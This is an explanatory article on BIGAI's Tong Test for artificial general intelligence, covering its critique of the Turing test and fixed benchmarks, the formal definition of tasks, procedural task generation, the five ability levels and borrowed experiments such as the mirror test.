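# The Tong Test: BIGAI's graded levels of ability and value for artificial general intelligence

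## Who proposed the Tong Test and why

The Tong Test measures how close an artificial agent has come to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, software that can match or outdo humans at most cognitive tasks. Researchers at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) and their collaborators proposed it in 2023. An evaluator places the agent in a simulated three-dimensional world, such as a family home, and observes what it does. The agent receives five grades for abilities (vision, language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning) and a sixth for values, meaning what it treats as worth doing when nobody has told it what to do. Each grade runs from L1, for the simplest tasks or most basic values, to L5, for the most demanding. The designers based these levels partly on milestones of child development.

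"Tong" is the pronunciation of the Chinese character 通, which stands for "general" in the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence. BIGAI often writes the test's name as one word, TongTest, and uses "Tong" in the names of many other things it builds, including Tong Tong, a simulated little girl that it presents as a prototype general agent.

### BIGAI and "small data, big tasks"

Song-Chun Zhu, a computer-vision researcher formerly at the University of California, Los Angeles, founded BIGAI in September 2020 after 28 years in the United States. He directs the institute and heads Peking University's institute for AI. BIGAI is backed by the Beijing city government and China's Ministry of Science and Technology, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. No other Chinese AI lab has so openly made AGI its only mission, according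 to *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Zhu has told state bodies that the project is as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the Cold War programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. CSET also reports that the institute has recruited some 30 leading scientists with degrees from top American and British universities.

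BIGAI chose not to compete on very large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Its slogan for the alternative is "small data, big tasks". In the abstract of a 2025 ICLR talk, *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, Zhu contrasts this with "large data for small tasks", the statistical approach in which engineers train a system on a large number of examples to do something narrow, such as labelling photographs. Zhu claims to have helped pioneer that approach from the early 1990s. Since 2010 Zhu has argued instead for an agent that learns from modest experience, as a child does, and applies what it learns to a wide range of situations. Such an agent would be "value-driven" rather than "data-driven", making plans from its own desires and goals.

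In a March 2025 feature in the journal *Science*, which BIGAI reproduces in *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破*, Zhu says that today's popular models are not truly intelligent, and compares calling them AI to calling a multifunction phone "smart".

The Tong Test follows from this programme. If intelligence is how much an agent can do after little training, then a score on one narrow task after extensive training measures the wrong thing. The connection also makes the test less neutral, because BIGAI held a definite view of general intelligence before it designed the test, and it built Tong Tong on the same view.

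### The case against the Turing test and fixed benchmarks

Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) distinguish two senses of "general" in *The Tong Test*. An ordinary AI system generalises when it performs well on data it did not see in training, as when a program that has learned to recognise dogs recognises a new dog. AGI has to generalise across tasks. It must behave sensibly in situations nobody foresaw, including ones that require a kind of action its developers never planned for. Peng and colleagues criticise existing tests for measuring the ordinary kind of generality, or for measuring little at all.

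They count the Turing test among the latter. In Alan Turing's original "imitation game", a person exchanges written messages with an unseen partner and tries to tell whether it is a human or a machine. Peng and colleagues grant that this gives a simple, workable definition of machine intelligence, but they find it a poor measuring instrument. The outcome is pass or fail, so it cannot show that one machine is a little more capable than another. The verdict also depends on what the judge knows, and several chatbots have passed by using response tricks, with little intelligence. Most seriously for their purposes, the test involves only language, so a machine could do well without being able to find its way across a room.

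These points are strong, but the Tong Test still relies on human judgment, using it to design a scale rather than to score a conversation. Its designers set the levels using AI experts' opinions as well as infant milestones. They also want people to enter some of the simulated scenes and interact with the agent, which they describe as following the philosophy of the Turing test.

Peng and colleagues also criticize benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare systems. Some are datasets, such as ImageNet, which tests image classification, GLUE, which tests several kinds of language understanding, and BIG-bench, which collects more than 200 tasks for language models. Others are simulated environments, such as AI2-THOR and VirtualHome, where an agent can move about and handle objects. OpenAI also tested its GPT-4 model on exams written for people, including the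 American bar exam. Peng and colleagues object that all of these tests consist of a limited number of tasks that people defined in advance. They extend this objection even to Artificial Open World, a proposal by Xu and Ren in which developers would not see the test world before the test began.

The objection rests on an argument about counting tasks. Suppose that 100 tasks are too few to show that a system is general. One more task can hardly make the difference, so 101 are also too few, and the same reasoning applies to every larger number. Peng and colleagues conclude that general intelligence cannot depend on any particular number of tasks.

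The argument resembles the old puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap, and it proves less than it appears to. Even without a sharp boundary, success on ten thousand varied tasks is far better evidence of generality than success on ten. The argument also applies to every possible test, including the Tong Test. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that no evaluator can take an agent through infinitely many tasks, and they propose a finite selection that represents different combinations of abilities and values. Their design differs from a fixed benchmark mainly because it requires evaluators to generate new scenes for each test, so that an agent cannot succeed by practising on old ones.

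The authors were also responding to the excitement over the GPT models. They argued that these models were not AGI because they were statistical systems that stayed within language and did not set themselves tasks. They cited work comparing language models with children on experiments from developmental psychology, in which the models had particular trouble with causal reasoning. Part of this description is now out of date, since general-purpose models are no longer limited to text. BIGAI's public test site, the *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System*, now ranks models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on chores in a simulated home. Progress with images or simulated bodies does not answer the separate objection that such models lack values of their own to act on.

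### DEPSI and the five features

Peng and colleagues want to test AGI in an environment of "dynamic embodied physical and social interactions" (DEPSI) instead of with conversations and problem sets. The environment changes while the agent acts. The agent perceives and acts through a real or simulated body, and has to take into account physical facts such as gravity and the beliefs and wishes of other agents who share the space. They compare this with how psychologists assess infants, who cannot sit a written exam, by interacting with them face to face and observing what they do.

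Their examples involve an AGI that serves a household. It may find a baby crying on the floor. Ignoring the baby would be a failure, even though nobody has asked the AGI to do anything and perhaps nobody ever trained it for this. It may also find a hundred-dollar bill on the ground next to a spilled cup of coffee. A machine that has learned only to clear the floor might throw out the bill with the mess, because it has not learned what money means to people. In a third case, a small child asks for sharp scissors to play with, and obeying would be a mistake.

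A good chatbot might well describe the right response to each of these situations if asked in writing. But whoever wrote the question would already have picked out the baby or the banknote from everything else in the room. In DEPSI the agent has to notice these things for itself and then carry out the response. Peng and colleagues hold that only this kind of setting can properly reveal abilities such as common sense and reading other people's intentions.

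From these requirements they derive five features that an evaluation of AGI should look for:

- An AGI can take on infinite tasks, in the sense of an open-ended range that nobody has defined in advance.
- Through self-driven task generation, it works out what needs doing without detailed instructions from a person.
- Value alignment means that the values behind its choices agree with those of human society.
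- With causal understanding, it grasps the natural and social laws that determine which actions will lead to a result.
- Embodiment gives it some physical or virtual form through which it can take part in human life and work.

Peng and colleagues compare three of these to the three parts of intelligence in the psychologist Robert Sternberg's triarchic theory. They match embodiment with practical intelligence, self-drive with creative intelligence and causal understanding with analytical intelligence. The likeness is loose, since Sternberg's practical intelligence is a capacity to adapt to different contexts, which a person may do without much use of the body.

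The list is more demanding than the usual definition of AGI. CSET's briefing, for instance, defines AGI by its performance relative to human cognition on most tasks, so a program with no body and no goals of its own could meet that definition but not the one from Peng and colleagues. Value alignment is the most unusual entry, because it makes good conduct part of what "general" means. A very capable agent with harmful values would not count as AGI under this list, though others would call it a dangerous AGI. Peng and colleagues do not rely on the definition for safety, and also call for systems independent of the agent to regulate the tasks it sets itself and the actions it takes.

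BIGAI has since revised the article's list of five basic features. Its brochure *迈向通用人工智能* ("Towards General Artificial Intelligence") lists three.

### What an agent understands and what it wants

The split between five ability grades and one value grade reflects a theory of how an agent works. Peng and colleagues divide the agent into a U-system and a V-system. The U-system is the agent's understanding of the outside world, including how objects and people behave and what rules apply. The V-system consists of value functions, which express how desirable the agent finds different states of affairs. The agent is motivated to act by its values and uses its understanding to determine how.

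Peng and colleagues illustrate this with a monkey and a banana. Hunger, which belongs to the V-system, gives the monkey the goal of getting the banana. The monkey knows it cannot jump two metres straight up, which is knowledge that belongs to the U-system, so it climbs the tree instead. They call this sequence the value-causality-behaviour chain and suggest that it may underlie intelligence in general. They want to grade the two systems separately because an ability test would not detect a difference in values. For example, two agents may know equally well how to stack plates so that they do not fall, but if only one of them cares about tidiness, only that one will clear a messy table without being asked.

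"Value" has a narrower technical meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and reward. It means the reward the system can expect from a given state if it follows a given strategy. Value in this sense serves a particular goal, while the values in the V-system are meant to hold across tasks. For example, an agent may prefer cooperation to competition, or blue to red, whatever it is doing.

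BIGAI's Chinese publications name the two systems using terms from Chinese philosophy. The V-system is *xin* (心), the heart or mind, and the U-system is *li* (理), principle. BIGAI says it aims to give machines a heart, so that *xin* drives *li*. In his talk, Zhu adds a third component, C, for the cognitive architecture that connects U and V, and treats every AGI system as a point in a space with dimensions C, U and V. He also describes U there as representing skills, which is closer to what the ability grades measure than "understanding of rules" is.

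### From proposal to standard

The article appeared in *Engineering*, the journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Nanowerk published the announcement, *The Tong test* (2023), on 21 September 2023, and the printed article followed in March 2024 and was featured on the journal's cover. The journal classes it as a perspective, a format for arguments and proposals, so Peng and colleagues present a design and report no test results for AI models or children. Any evidence that the grades measure what they should has to come from later work. They already had some parts of the platform, including VRGym and VRKitchen, two virtual environments where people and AI agents can interact, but they described the platform itself as a prototype.

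BIGAI dates its book on standards, ratings, testing and architecture for AGI to 2024. An English-language book, *TongTest* by Zhu, Peng and colleagues, has a nearly identical subtitle. BIGAI's *Latest Updates* records the official launch of the test and its platform at the 2025 Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing, and the opening of the public test site in March 2026. On 27 May 2026, the Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation issued a related standard, *Specification of Visual Cognitive Ability Test of Artificial General Intelligence*, which took effect on 1 September. The standard covers only visual ability in the home and lists BIGAI first among the organisations that drafted it.

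## How the test defines a task and generates new ones

The Tong Test defines a task as a change in the state of the world. Peng and colleagues specify the starting state and the desired end state, and leave open what the agent does in between. A task could be filling a cup, pressing a button or letting someone know where the keys are. A computer program can generate new tasks by varying the starting and end states.

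### A task as two sets of states

The formal definition is:

T = (φ_initial, φ_target)

T is the task, φ_initial is the set of states in which it may start, and φ_target is the set of states that count as success. A state, written s, is a full description of the simulated world at one moment. Each set has the form:

φ = {s | fᵢ(s) = tᵢ for i = 1, 2, …, k}

Each function fᵢ picks out one feature of a state, such as the distance between two objects, and tᵢ is the value that feature must have. A state belongs to the set if all k features have their required values.

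Peng and colleagues define a task's start and end as sets of states because a changing world hardly ever returns to exactly the same state. If a task had to start from one exact state, an evaluator could hardly set it up twice, and if it had to end in one, an agent could fail because a chair was a millimetre out of place. The states in a set can differ in other ways, but they are all equivalent for the purposes of the task.

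The evaluator's choice of features therefore affects which results count as success. If the list is too short, the evaluator will accept results that nobody wanted, such as a full cup in a kitchen with a flooded floor, and if it is too long, the evaluator will reject sensible solutions. The definition also has no separate place for constraints on how the agent reaches the target, such as not waking the baby, so an evaluator can include one only by adding a record of past events to the state. By contrast, *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey of robots that plan and act by themselves, lists constraints as part of the task, alongside the goal, the initial state and the conditions for success.

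The basic form of this definition is older than the Tong Test, although Peng and colleagues call their definition novel. *BEHAVIOR* (2021), a benchmark of simulated household activities, defined each activity by two logical conditions, one for the start and one for the goal. The Tong Test's main addition is to include people's beliefs in the state.

BIGAI has since used other definitions. *A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Zhu and Peng co-wrote, defines a task as the path from the current situation to the desired one. The 2026 Beijing standard that BIGAI helped draft defines it as a structured set of action sequences. The choice of definition affects how tasks are counted. Filling a cup from the tap and filling it from a bottle are one task if only the starting and desired situations matter, but two if the path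 or the actions matter.

### Physical and social states

Peng and colleagues divide the state of the world into a physical part and a social part. The physical part consists of quantities such as the position of an object, and the social part consists of agents' probabilistic estimates of those quantities. Agents form these estimates from what they observe, what they do and what others tell them, so the estimates can differ from the physical state. For example, if someone moves a cup from the cupboard to the kitchen table while its owner is out, the physical state changes, but the owner is still 80% sure that the cup is in the cupboard.

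This account of social life is narrow because it covers only estimates of where things are, which leaves out promises, grudges and a baby's distress. Peng and colleagues say that social tasks also require an understanding of other people's values, but their description of the social state does not include them. To test whether an agent can comfort someone, an evaluator would have to add variables.

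The Tong Test ties a task's complexity to the scale of the physical and social states that the agent has to change. The simplest tasks are atomic actions, such as pressing a button, which hardly divide into smaller steps. Composite tasks combine several such actions, and a demanding one might require the agent to make a tool that it needs for another task. To lay a table for three people, the agent has to change the positions of several plates and cups. If the three people also have to know that dinner is ready, the agent has to change three beliefs as well.

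More changes also mean more possible plans. An agent can make three separate changes in six different orders, and ten changes in more than 3.6 million. Having so many possible orders makes a task harder only when some steps have to come before others. The number of changes is therefore only a rough guide to difficulty. Carrying forty books to another shelf changes forty positions, but may be easier for a robot than opening one childproof bottle.

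### Parse graphs and fluent space

To generate tasks, a program needs a scene description it can alter piece by piece. Peng and colleagues use a parse graph, which breaks a scene into its parts and the spatial, temporal and causal relations between them. In an example from He, Fang and colleagues, the parse graph of a kitchen has nodes for the stove, the pot and the ingredients. One link records that the pot is on the stove, and another records that the stove heats the pot.

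Some attributes of a scene change over time, such as the temperature of a pot or what a cook believes about it. Peng and colleagues call these fluents and cite Isaac Newton's work on calculus for the term. Fluent space contains every combination of values that a scene's fluents can take. A point in this space gives the value of each fluent at one moment, and a task is a move from one point to another.

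This wording differs slightly from the formal definition, in which a task runs between sets. The two are consistent if the program picks a single point to build a concrete scene and the evaluator then uses a set to judge whether the agent succeeded.

The generation process works as follows:

1. The program samples a configuration, which is a combination of objects, physical and social fluents, and actions.
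2. The platform builds a three-dimensional scene that matches it.
3. Another point in fluent space supplies the target.
4. The program samples from the parse graph to split the task into subtasks.

Repeating the process with another configuration gives another task. Peng and colleagues intend to sample only "reasonable" room layouts, so someone must decide which layouts qualify. In BIGAI's simulator, a program recombines rooms and swaps objects, and human designers then remove implausible scenes (Sun, Wu and colleagues, *TongSIM*, 2025).

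Programs can also build tasks from the bottom up. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses the same simulator, joins a few atomic actions into basic household tasks and then combines elements of several basic tasks into advanced ones. Each task has a graph of the intermediate states an agent may pass through.

Tests of values omit the third step. The evaluator supplies a starting scene but no target, and observes which target the agent chooses.

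### An example in symbols

Suppose an empty cup stands on a kitchen table and the agent has to fill it. Two features are enough to define the task:

- f₁(s) is 0 if the cup is empty, 1 if it is at least nine-tenths full, and ½ if it is in between.
- f₂(s) is 1 if the cup stands upright on the table, and 0 otherwise.

The two sets are then:

φ_initial = {s | f₁(s) = 0, f₂(s) = 1}

φ_target = {s | f₁(s) = 1, f₂(s) = 1}

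Only f₁ differs between them. It has a cut-off at nine-tenths because the definition requires features to match their values exactly. Without the cut-off, a cup one drop short of an exact volume would count as a failure.

To split the task into subtasks, let f₃(s) be 1 if the cup is under the tap and 0 otherwise. One possible sequence is:

φ_initial → {s | f₁(s) = 0, f₃(s) = 1} → {s | f₁(s) = 1, f₃(s) = 1} → φ_target

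The agent takes the cup to the tap, fills it and brings it back. Each arrow is a small task that ends in the set where the next one begins. An agent that brings a jug to the table instead skips both middle sets but still completes the whole task. Subtasks are therefore useful for building tasks but less reliable for judging whether an agent has completed them.

For the social version, suppose that Anna saw the empty cup and then went into another room. The agent now has to fill the cup and make sure that Anna knows it is full. Let f₄(s) be the value of f₁ that Anna considers most probable. The sets become:

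φ_initial = {s | f₁(s) = 0, f₂(s) = 1, f₄(s) = 0}

φ_target = {s | f₁(s) = 1, f₂(s) = 1, f₄(s) = 1}

| Moment | Cup (f₁) | Anna's belief (f₄) | Is the belief true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Empty (0) | Empty (0) | Yes |
| The agent has filled the cup unseen | Full (1) | Empty (0) | No |
| The agent has told Anna | Full (1) | Full (1) | Yes |

Filling the cup makes Anna's belief false, and the agent has to notice this to finish the task. The example also shows how easily an evaluator can write the wrong target. The target has to state both that the cup is full and that Anna's belief is true, or f₄(s) = f₁(s). If it stated only the second condition, the agent would have succeeded before it did anything. If the task started from the middle row of the table, the agent could then succeed by pouring the water away.

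The value of f₄ is also hard to find. A program can store the beliefs of a simulated character, but it has no direct access to the beliefs of real people who enter a scene. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which several agents share a simulated home, uses a simpler rule, under which an agent knows a fact once it has observed the fact directly or received a message about it. This is easy to check, but it does not account for whether a person was paying attention or believed the message.

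Juneja and colleagues' notation also covers beliefs about beliefs. If agent A puts a bowl on a table and agent B has to confirm this, B must know that the bowl is there. If agent C has to verify that B knows, C must know something about B's knowledge. They stop at three layers because deeper ones are difficult even for people. Peng and colleagues describe a social state made up of estimates of physical facts, which strictly does not include even the second layer.

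Their results suggest that agents find it harder to act on such beliefs than to report them. On the harder half of the benchmark, none of seven leading models completed any task in all three attempts, although on average they answered 45% of direct questions about other agents' knowledge correctly. The models did so badly on the tasks partly because Juneja and colleagues generated them mostly from examples that current models had failed. That choice is less likely to explain the gap between answering and acting, because both scores come from the same tasks.

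### The N + 1 argument

Peng and colleagues want the test to generate unlimited tasks because they argue that if N tasks do not make a system general, then neither do N + 1. Together with the premise that one task is not enough, this implies that no finite number is enough. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject the step from N to N + 1.

There is good reason to reject it, as with the heap of sand. A common reply to that puzzle is that being a heap is a matter of degree, and many tiny differences can add up to a large one. Generality seems to work the same way.

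Something can be a matter of degree without having a cut-off or even a unit. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that people can sometimes compare two things without being able to measure them. If one household robot can do everything that another can and also cook, it is the more general of the two. But if one can only cook and the other can only garden, there may be no answer to which is more general. In comments on the Tong Test that appear in Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel similarly said that general intelligence is not defined as precisely as temperature or pressure, and that standard tests are useful tools rather than definitive measuring devices.

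A better argument against fixed tests is that developers could in principle write a separate program for each task on a published list, however long, and combine them. The result would pass the whole test but fail at any new task. This is a reason to keep the tasks unpredictable, but that doesn't require infinitely many, because an evaluator can draw a hundred tasks from a large hidden pool.

Performing or generating infinitely many tasks is also easier than it sounds. A thermostat that can bring a room to any temperature between 15 and 25 °C can reach infinitely many target states, so under the formal definition it can perform infinitely many tasks. Because fluent space is continuous, a generator can produce endless tasks by moving a cup slightly further along a table each time, but an agent that solved them all would have shown only that it can pick up a cup.

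Near-copies are a problem in practice too. In *Automatic Cognitive Task Generation for In-Situ Evaluation of Embodied Agents*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write household tasks, and only about 31% were sufficiently different from one another. Their own method raised that share to 54%.

A generator is also limited to the objects and fluents that its designers have given it. Without a fluent for who owns a banknote, for example, it cannot produce a task about returning one to its owner. People defined these objects and fluents in advance, just as they defined the tasks in the benchmarks that Peng and colleagues criticise. A generator can combine objects and fluents in ways its designers never thought of, which is a real advantage over a fixed list of tasks. But it is least likely to produce events that nobody planned for, which are the surprises Peng and colleagues most want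 to test. They suggest bringing human participants into some scenes to make them less predictable, which might help.

### Choosing a finite sample

Peng and colleagues propose a finite selection of tasks, which has to represent different combinations of abilities and values. Six dimensions with five levels each give 5⁶, or 15,625, possible combinations. They do not specify which combinations to include or how many tasks to run for each.

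BIGAI claims more for the test's task generation in some descriptions than in others. The English abstract of the 2023 article describes the test as "allowing for infinite task generation", while BIGAI's Chinese abstract presents unlimited tasks as a goal. On the test's public site, BIGAI's *General Testing* offers random generation and complex combinations of scenarios such as tidying a desk. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an "unbounded set of composite tasks" and tests models on eight types. Under the Beijing standard, the tester selects M task categories, and the system randomly generates several tasks in each. The standard does not specify M or the number of tasks per category.

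A finite sample can still support broad conclusions, as opinion polls do, but only if the evaluator defines the population it is drawn from. The Tong Test would need to define a population of tasks, such as everything that comes up in a family home over a year. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024), the successor to BEHAVIOR, for example, uses 1,000 everyday activities chosen to reflect human needs. Its developers then asked members of the public to define the starting and goal conditions for each. The list is finite and has the weaknesses that Peng and colleagues identify, but the link to human needs gives a reason for testing these activities rather than others.

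The evaluator would then have to decide how often each kind of task appears. If tasks appeared as often as they do in real life, most of a test might consist of moving dishes, and a child asking for scissors might never come up. The evaluator would learn more about safety by testing rare but serious situations more often, but the overall success rate would then no longer predict how the agent performs on an ordinary day unless it was corrected for how rare those situations are. The scheme would also need a rule for when two tasks are too similar to count separately.

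It would also need checks on the tasks. A randomly generated task may be impossible, or may already be complete at the start, as in the example of Anna's belief. Juneja and colleagues run each candidate task with all private information revealed to every agent, and discard the task if the agents still fail. This helps to separate failures of social understanding from failures to find or handle objects. The check also removes any task beyond the physical skills of the checking agents, which would be a drawback in a test meant to measure those skills too.

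Some generators also make the tasks harder as the agent improves. This is useful for training, but it complicates comparisons because two agents may get different tests. To compare agents fairly, an evaluator could give each one fresh scenes while keeping the mix of tasks the same.

Finally, the scheme would need a rule for how many tasks are enough to support a given conclusion. An agent that succeeds 86% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of completing 20 independent tasks in a row, so a perfect score on 20 tasks is weak evidence of reliability. To establish a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need about 300 straight successes. These figures assume that the tasks are drawn independently from the same population, which would not be true of 300 versions of a task with the same cup on the same table.

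## The five levels of ability

A completed task is informative only if the evaluator knows which abilities it needed and how much of each. The Tong Test therefore assigns each task a level, from L1 to L5, in every dimension it draws on. In an example from Peng and colleagues, clearing a messy table requires level 2 vision, level 3 motor skills, and level 3 cognition and reasoning, along with level 2 on the separate scale for values.

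### The choice of abilities

Peng and colleagues say the five ability dimensions were inspired by the "core systems" of child development and the main branches of AI research. The link to AI research is easier to see, since vision, natural language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills and learning correspond to computer vision, language processing, automated reasoning, robotics and machine learning. The phrase "core systems" recalls a theory by the psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler, but the Tong Test doesn't use any of the systems in that theory as a dimension. Spelke and Kinzler hold that infants have separate systems for representing objects, actions, number and space, and perhaps another for social partners.

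Data from children suggest yet another division. Peng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Human Intelligence-Inspired Testing for the Developmental Stages of Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an online survey of parents whose children were between three and six. The BIGAI team asked them to rate 124 behaviours on a five-point scale, from "cannot do it at all" to "can do it fully", and kept 333 valid replies. The team then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups behaviours whose scores tend to rise and fall together, and found three groups:

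- cognitive reasoning, such as spotting patterns and playing number-guessing games
- motor control, such as turning on a light and playing hopscotch
- social interaction, such as comforting someone and noticing chores that need doing

Vision, language and learning did not emerge as separate abilities. Understanding action words, which looks like a language skill, fell into the motor group.

The five dimensions may still be a good way to describe machines. Sight and speech distinguish a text-only chatbot from a warehouse robot, though they hardly distinguish children of this age, nearly all of whom can see and talk. But the case for these five dimensions then rests on how engineers divide up their field, with little support from how children develop.

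### What each level contains

In the text of their 2024 article, Peng and colleagues describe the levels mainly as a scale from simple to demanding tasks. Higher levels cover more of the world, much as a child's understanding widens with age. The text does not give a milestone for each level of each ability.

BIGAI's brochure fills in some of this with a chart with one short line per level, covering all the abilities together. The table below sorts the chart's entries by subject. The sorting is an interpretation, and a few entries could go elsewhere. For example, "skills" might belong under learning rather than movement.

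| Ability | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Basic perception | Vision | Spatial understanding | Scene understanding | – |
| Language | – | Vocabulary | Growing vocabulary | – | Verbal expression |
| Cognition and reasoning | Basic cognition and reasoning | Intuitive physics | Intuitive psychology | Rich emotion, social roles | Abstract thinking, social norms and ethics |
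| Motor skills | Basic movement | Skills | – | – | – |
| Learning | – | – | – | – | – |

Intuitive physics means everyday expectations about objects, for instance that a cup falls if nothing holds it up. Intuitive psychology means everyday expectations about people, for instance that they act on what they want and believe.

These headings only name kinds of ability, so an evaluator could not grade an agent with them alone. "Spatial understanding" might mean knowing that a vase is on a table or planning a route through a crowded flat. The chart also seems inconsistent with the table-clearing example. Stacking plates safely requires intuitive physics, which the chart places at L2, yet Peng and colleagues rate the task at level 3 for cognition and reasoning. Either L3 covers more than the chart shows, or the scale changed between the article and the brochure.

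Vision has the most detailed public description, in the Beijing standard that BIGAI helped to draft. The standard divides visual ability in the home into eight parts:

- the attributes of objects and the relations between them
- the states of objects, of surroundings and of the agent itself
- visual common sense
- events
- actions and intentions
- emotions
- the combined reading of images and text
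- responses to spoken or written instructions about what is in view

"The Tong Test" suggests typical tasks for each part, such as checking whether a system understands that a hidden object still exists, can tell if a pile of blocks would stay up, or knows that white may suggest a wedding in one culture and a funeral in another. But it does not rank the tasks or the eight parts from L1 to L5, so they show the breadth of visual ability without dividing it into levels.

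The dimensions are also hard to separate in the standard. Its drafters class reading a person's intentions as vision, although it could equally be cognition. In a worked example, they test visual common sense by having the agent choose a gift. Peng, He and colleagues describe the same task as a mix of social understanding, emotional understanding and knowledge of what someone likes. An agent that fails the task might therefore lose marks in either vision or cognition, depending on who classified the task.

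Vocabulary and verbal expression are hard for a child to acquire, but good chatbots have had both for years. If these were the real criteria for the language dimension, nearly every current model would reach L5 on it, and the scale could not separate them. The dimension would be more useful if it tested language tied to surroundings, such as working out which cup someone means by "the other one".

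The chart has no motor-skill entry clearly beyond L2, although the table-clearing example shows that at least one further level exists. Learning has no entry at all, which is surprising because BIGAI treats quick learning as central to intelligence in its "small data, big tasks" programme. Learning is also the hardest ability to grade, because an evaluator has to measure a change in performance. The evaluator could teach an agent an unfamiliar game and count the examples it needs, but a fair comparison between agents would also require knowing whether they had trained on similar games.

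BIGAI's publications use the word "level" in two ways. Where the article explains scoring, a level is a grade within one dimension, so an agent can be at L4 in language and L1 in motor skills. In the abstract, Peng and colleagues refer to five levels of milestones for AGI as a whole, and the brochure's chart fits that meaning better. An agent with uneven grades has no obvious place on the chart.

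### Three sources for the levels

Besides infant milestones and expert judgment, Peng and colleagues used a review of how AI has developed to set the levels.

For its milestones, the Tong Test paper cites three psychological tests, only one of which is specifically for infants and toddlers. The Bayley Scales of Infant and Toddler Development cover children from the first weeks of life to about three and a half years. An examiner plays with the child and notes what the child looks at, reaches for, says and does. The Stanford-Binet Intelligence Scales cover ages from about two into old age, and the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale starts at 16. Because the three tests together cover infancy to old age, the top of the Tong Test scale may lie well beyond childhood.

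Peng and colleagues value such tests because they set out which abilities people reach at which stage, and because their tasks draw on several abilities at once. Early versions of the Stanford-Binet sorted questions by the age at which a typical child could answer them, which gave each child a "mental age". Modern versions mostly compare people with others of their own age. Peng, He and colleagues return to something like the older idea by proposing to measure an AI system's "cognitive age".

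Milestones describe what most children can do by a given age; those listed by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, are things that at least 75% of children can do. Doctors find such lists useful because abilities tend to develop together. A toddler who cannot stack two blocks may have a problem with eyesight, coordination or attention, and the task is a quick way to notice it. But engineers may have built a machine's ability to stack blocks separately from its other abilities, so success at the task is much weaker evidence of what else the machine can do.

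The role of expert judgment is harder to assess because Peng and colleagues do not explain how the experts assigned a task to a level or settled disagreements. They do thank eleven colleagues for discussions and for help in developing the paper and its five levels, and two others for advice on developmental psychology and AI. The OECD faces a similar difficulty with its AI Capability Indicators, which describe levels of AI ability in nine domains, including vision, social interaction and manipulation, and compare them with human skills. It published them as a beta version because it expects to need more work with AI researchers and psychologists to reach a firmer consensus.

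AI has often gained abilities in a different order from children. Computers beat the world chess champion long before robots could reliably tidy a kitchen, while children can put toys in a box years before they play good chess. Tidying would therefore be at a low level if the levels followed child development, but at a high level if they followed the history of AI. Peng and colleagues give no rule for choosing between the two orders.

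*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, an earlier roadmap for the field, also based its map of abilities mainly on developmental psychology. Its milestones, however, were seven scenarios for testing a system, and a scenario can be a useful goal even if nobody knows at what age a child could manage it.

### The mirror test and other borrowed experiments

Peng and colleagues also want to run classic psychological experiments on the platform, including tests of self-awareness, social values and theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what others believe and want. In a standard theory-of-mind test, a child watches a puppet put a marble in a basket and leave. A second puppet then moves the marble to a box, and the child has to predict where the first puppet will look for it. From about the age of four, most children correctly say the basket.

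Their main example is the mirror test, for which they cite a 1972 study by the psychologist Beulah Amsterdam. It has three steps:

1. An experimenter secretly puts a dot on the child's face, where the child cannot see it directly.
2. The experimenter places the child in front of a mirror.
3. If the child touches the mark on their own face, the experimenter counts this as a sign of self-recognition.

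The dot must be applied secretly because a child who had felt or seen it going on could touch it without using the mirror. A careful experimenter also checks that the child was not touching that spot beforehand. Most children in Western studies pass between about 18 and 24 months of age. Younger children often treat the reflection as a playmate.

A child who passes the mirror test has connected the moving image with their own body and used it to find something they could not otherwise see. Although passing does not by itself establish a wider sense of self, psychologists often take it as an early sign of one, partly because children begin to use their own names and show embarrassment at around the same age.

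On the Tong Test platform, the evaluator could add a dot to the agent's simulated face and put a mirror in the room. To pass without special preparation, the agent would have to notice that the figure in the mirror moves whenever the agent does, spot the dot, and work out from the reflection where the dot is on its own head. Passing this way would be good evidence that the agent has a usable model of its own body.

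An agent could also pass the mirror test in much less interesting ways. A programmer could store a picture of the agent's normal face and add an instruction to touch any part that looks different. A multimodal model was probably trained on many descriptions of the test, and might recognise the set-up and reproduce what a successful subject does. The interface could also reveal the answer. In the 2026 study, the BIGAI team gave models written descriptions of the objects in the scene as well as a picture from the agent's viewpoint. If such a description mentioned a dot on the agent's forehead, the agent could pass without using the mirror.

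Failure would be ambiguous too. Children usually touch the dot because it surprises or bothers them, but an agent may recognise itself and have no interest in removing the dot. The mirror test therefore depends on both what the agent wants and what it understands, which Peng and colleagues otherwise take care to separate. An evaluator could reduce the problem by asking the agent to remove anything unusual from its face, but the instruction would make the test easier.

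Peng and colleagues go further and suggest that interactive tasks might help settle whether an AGI has consciousness and a mind. These tasks would cover self-knowledge, self-control, curiosity and the experience of existence. The first three have fairly clear behavioural signs, but the experience of existence does not. Passing the mirror test would not be such a sign, as the simple program with the stored picture shows.

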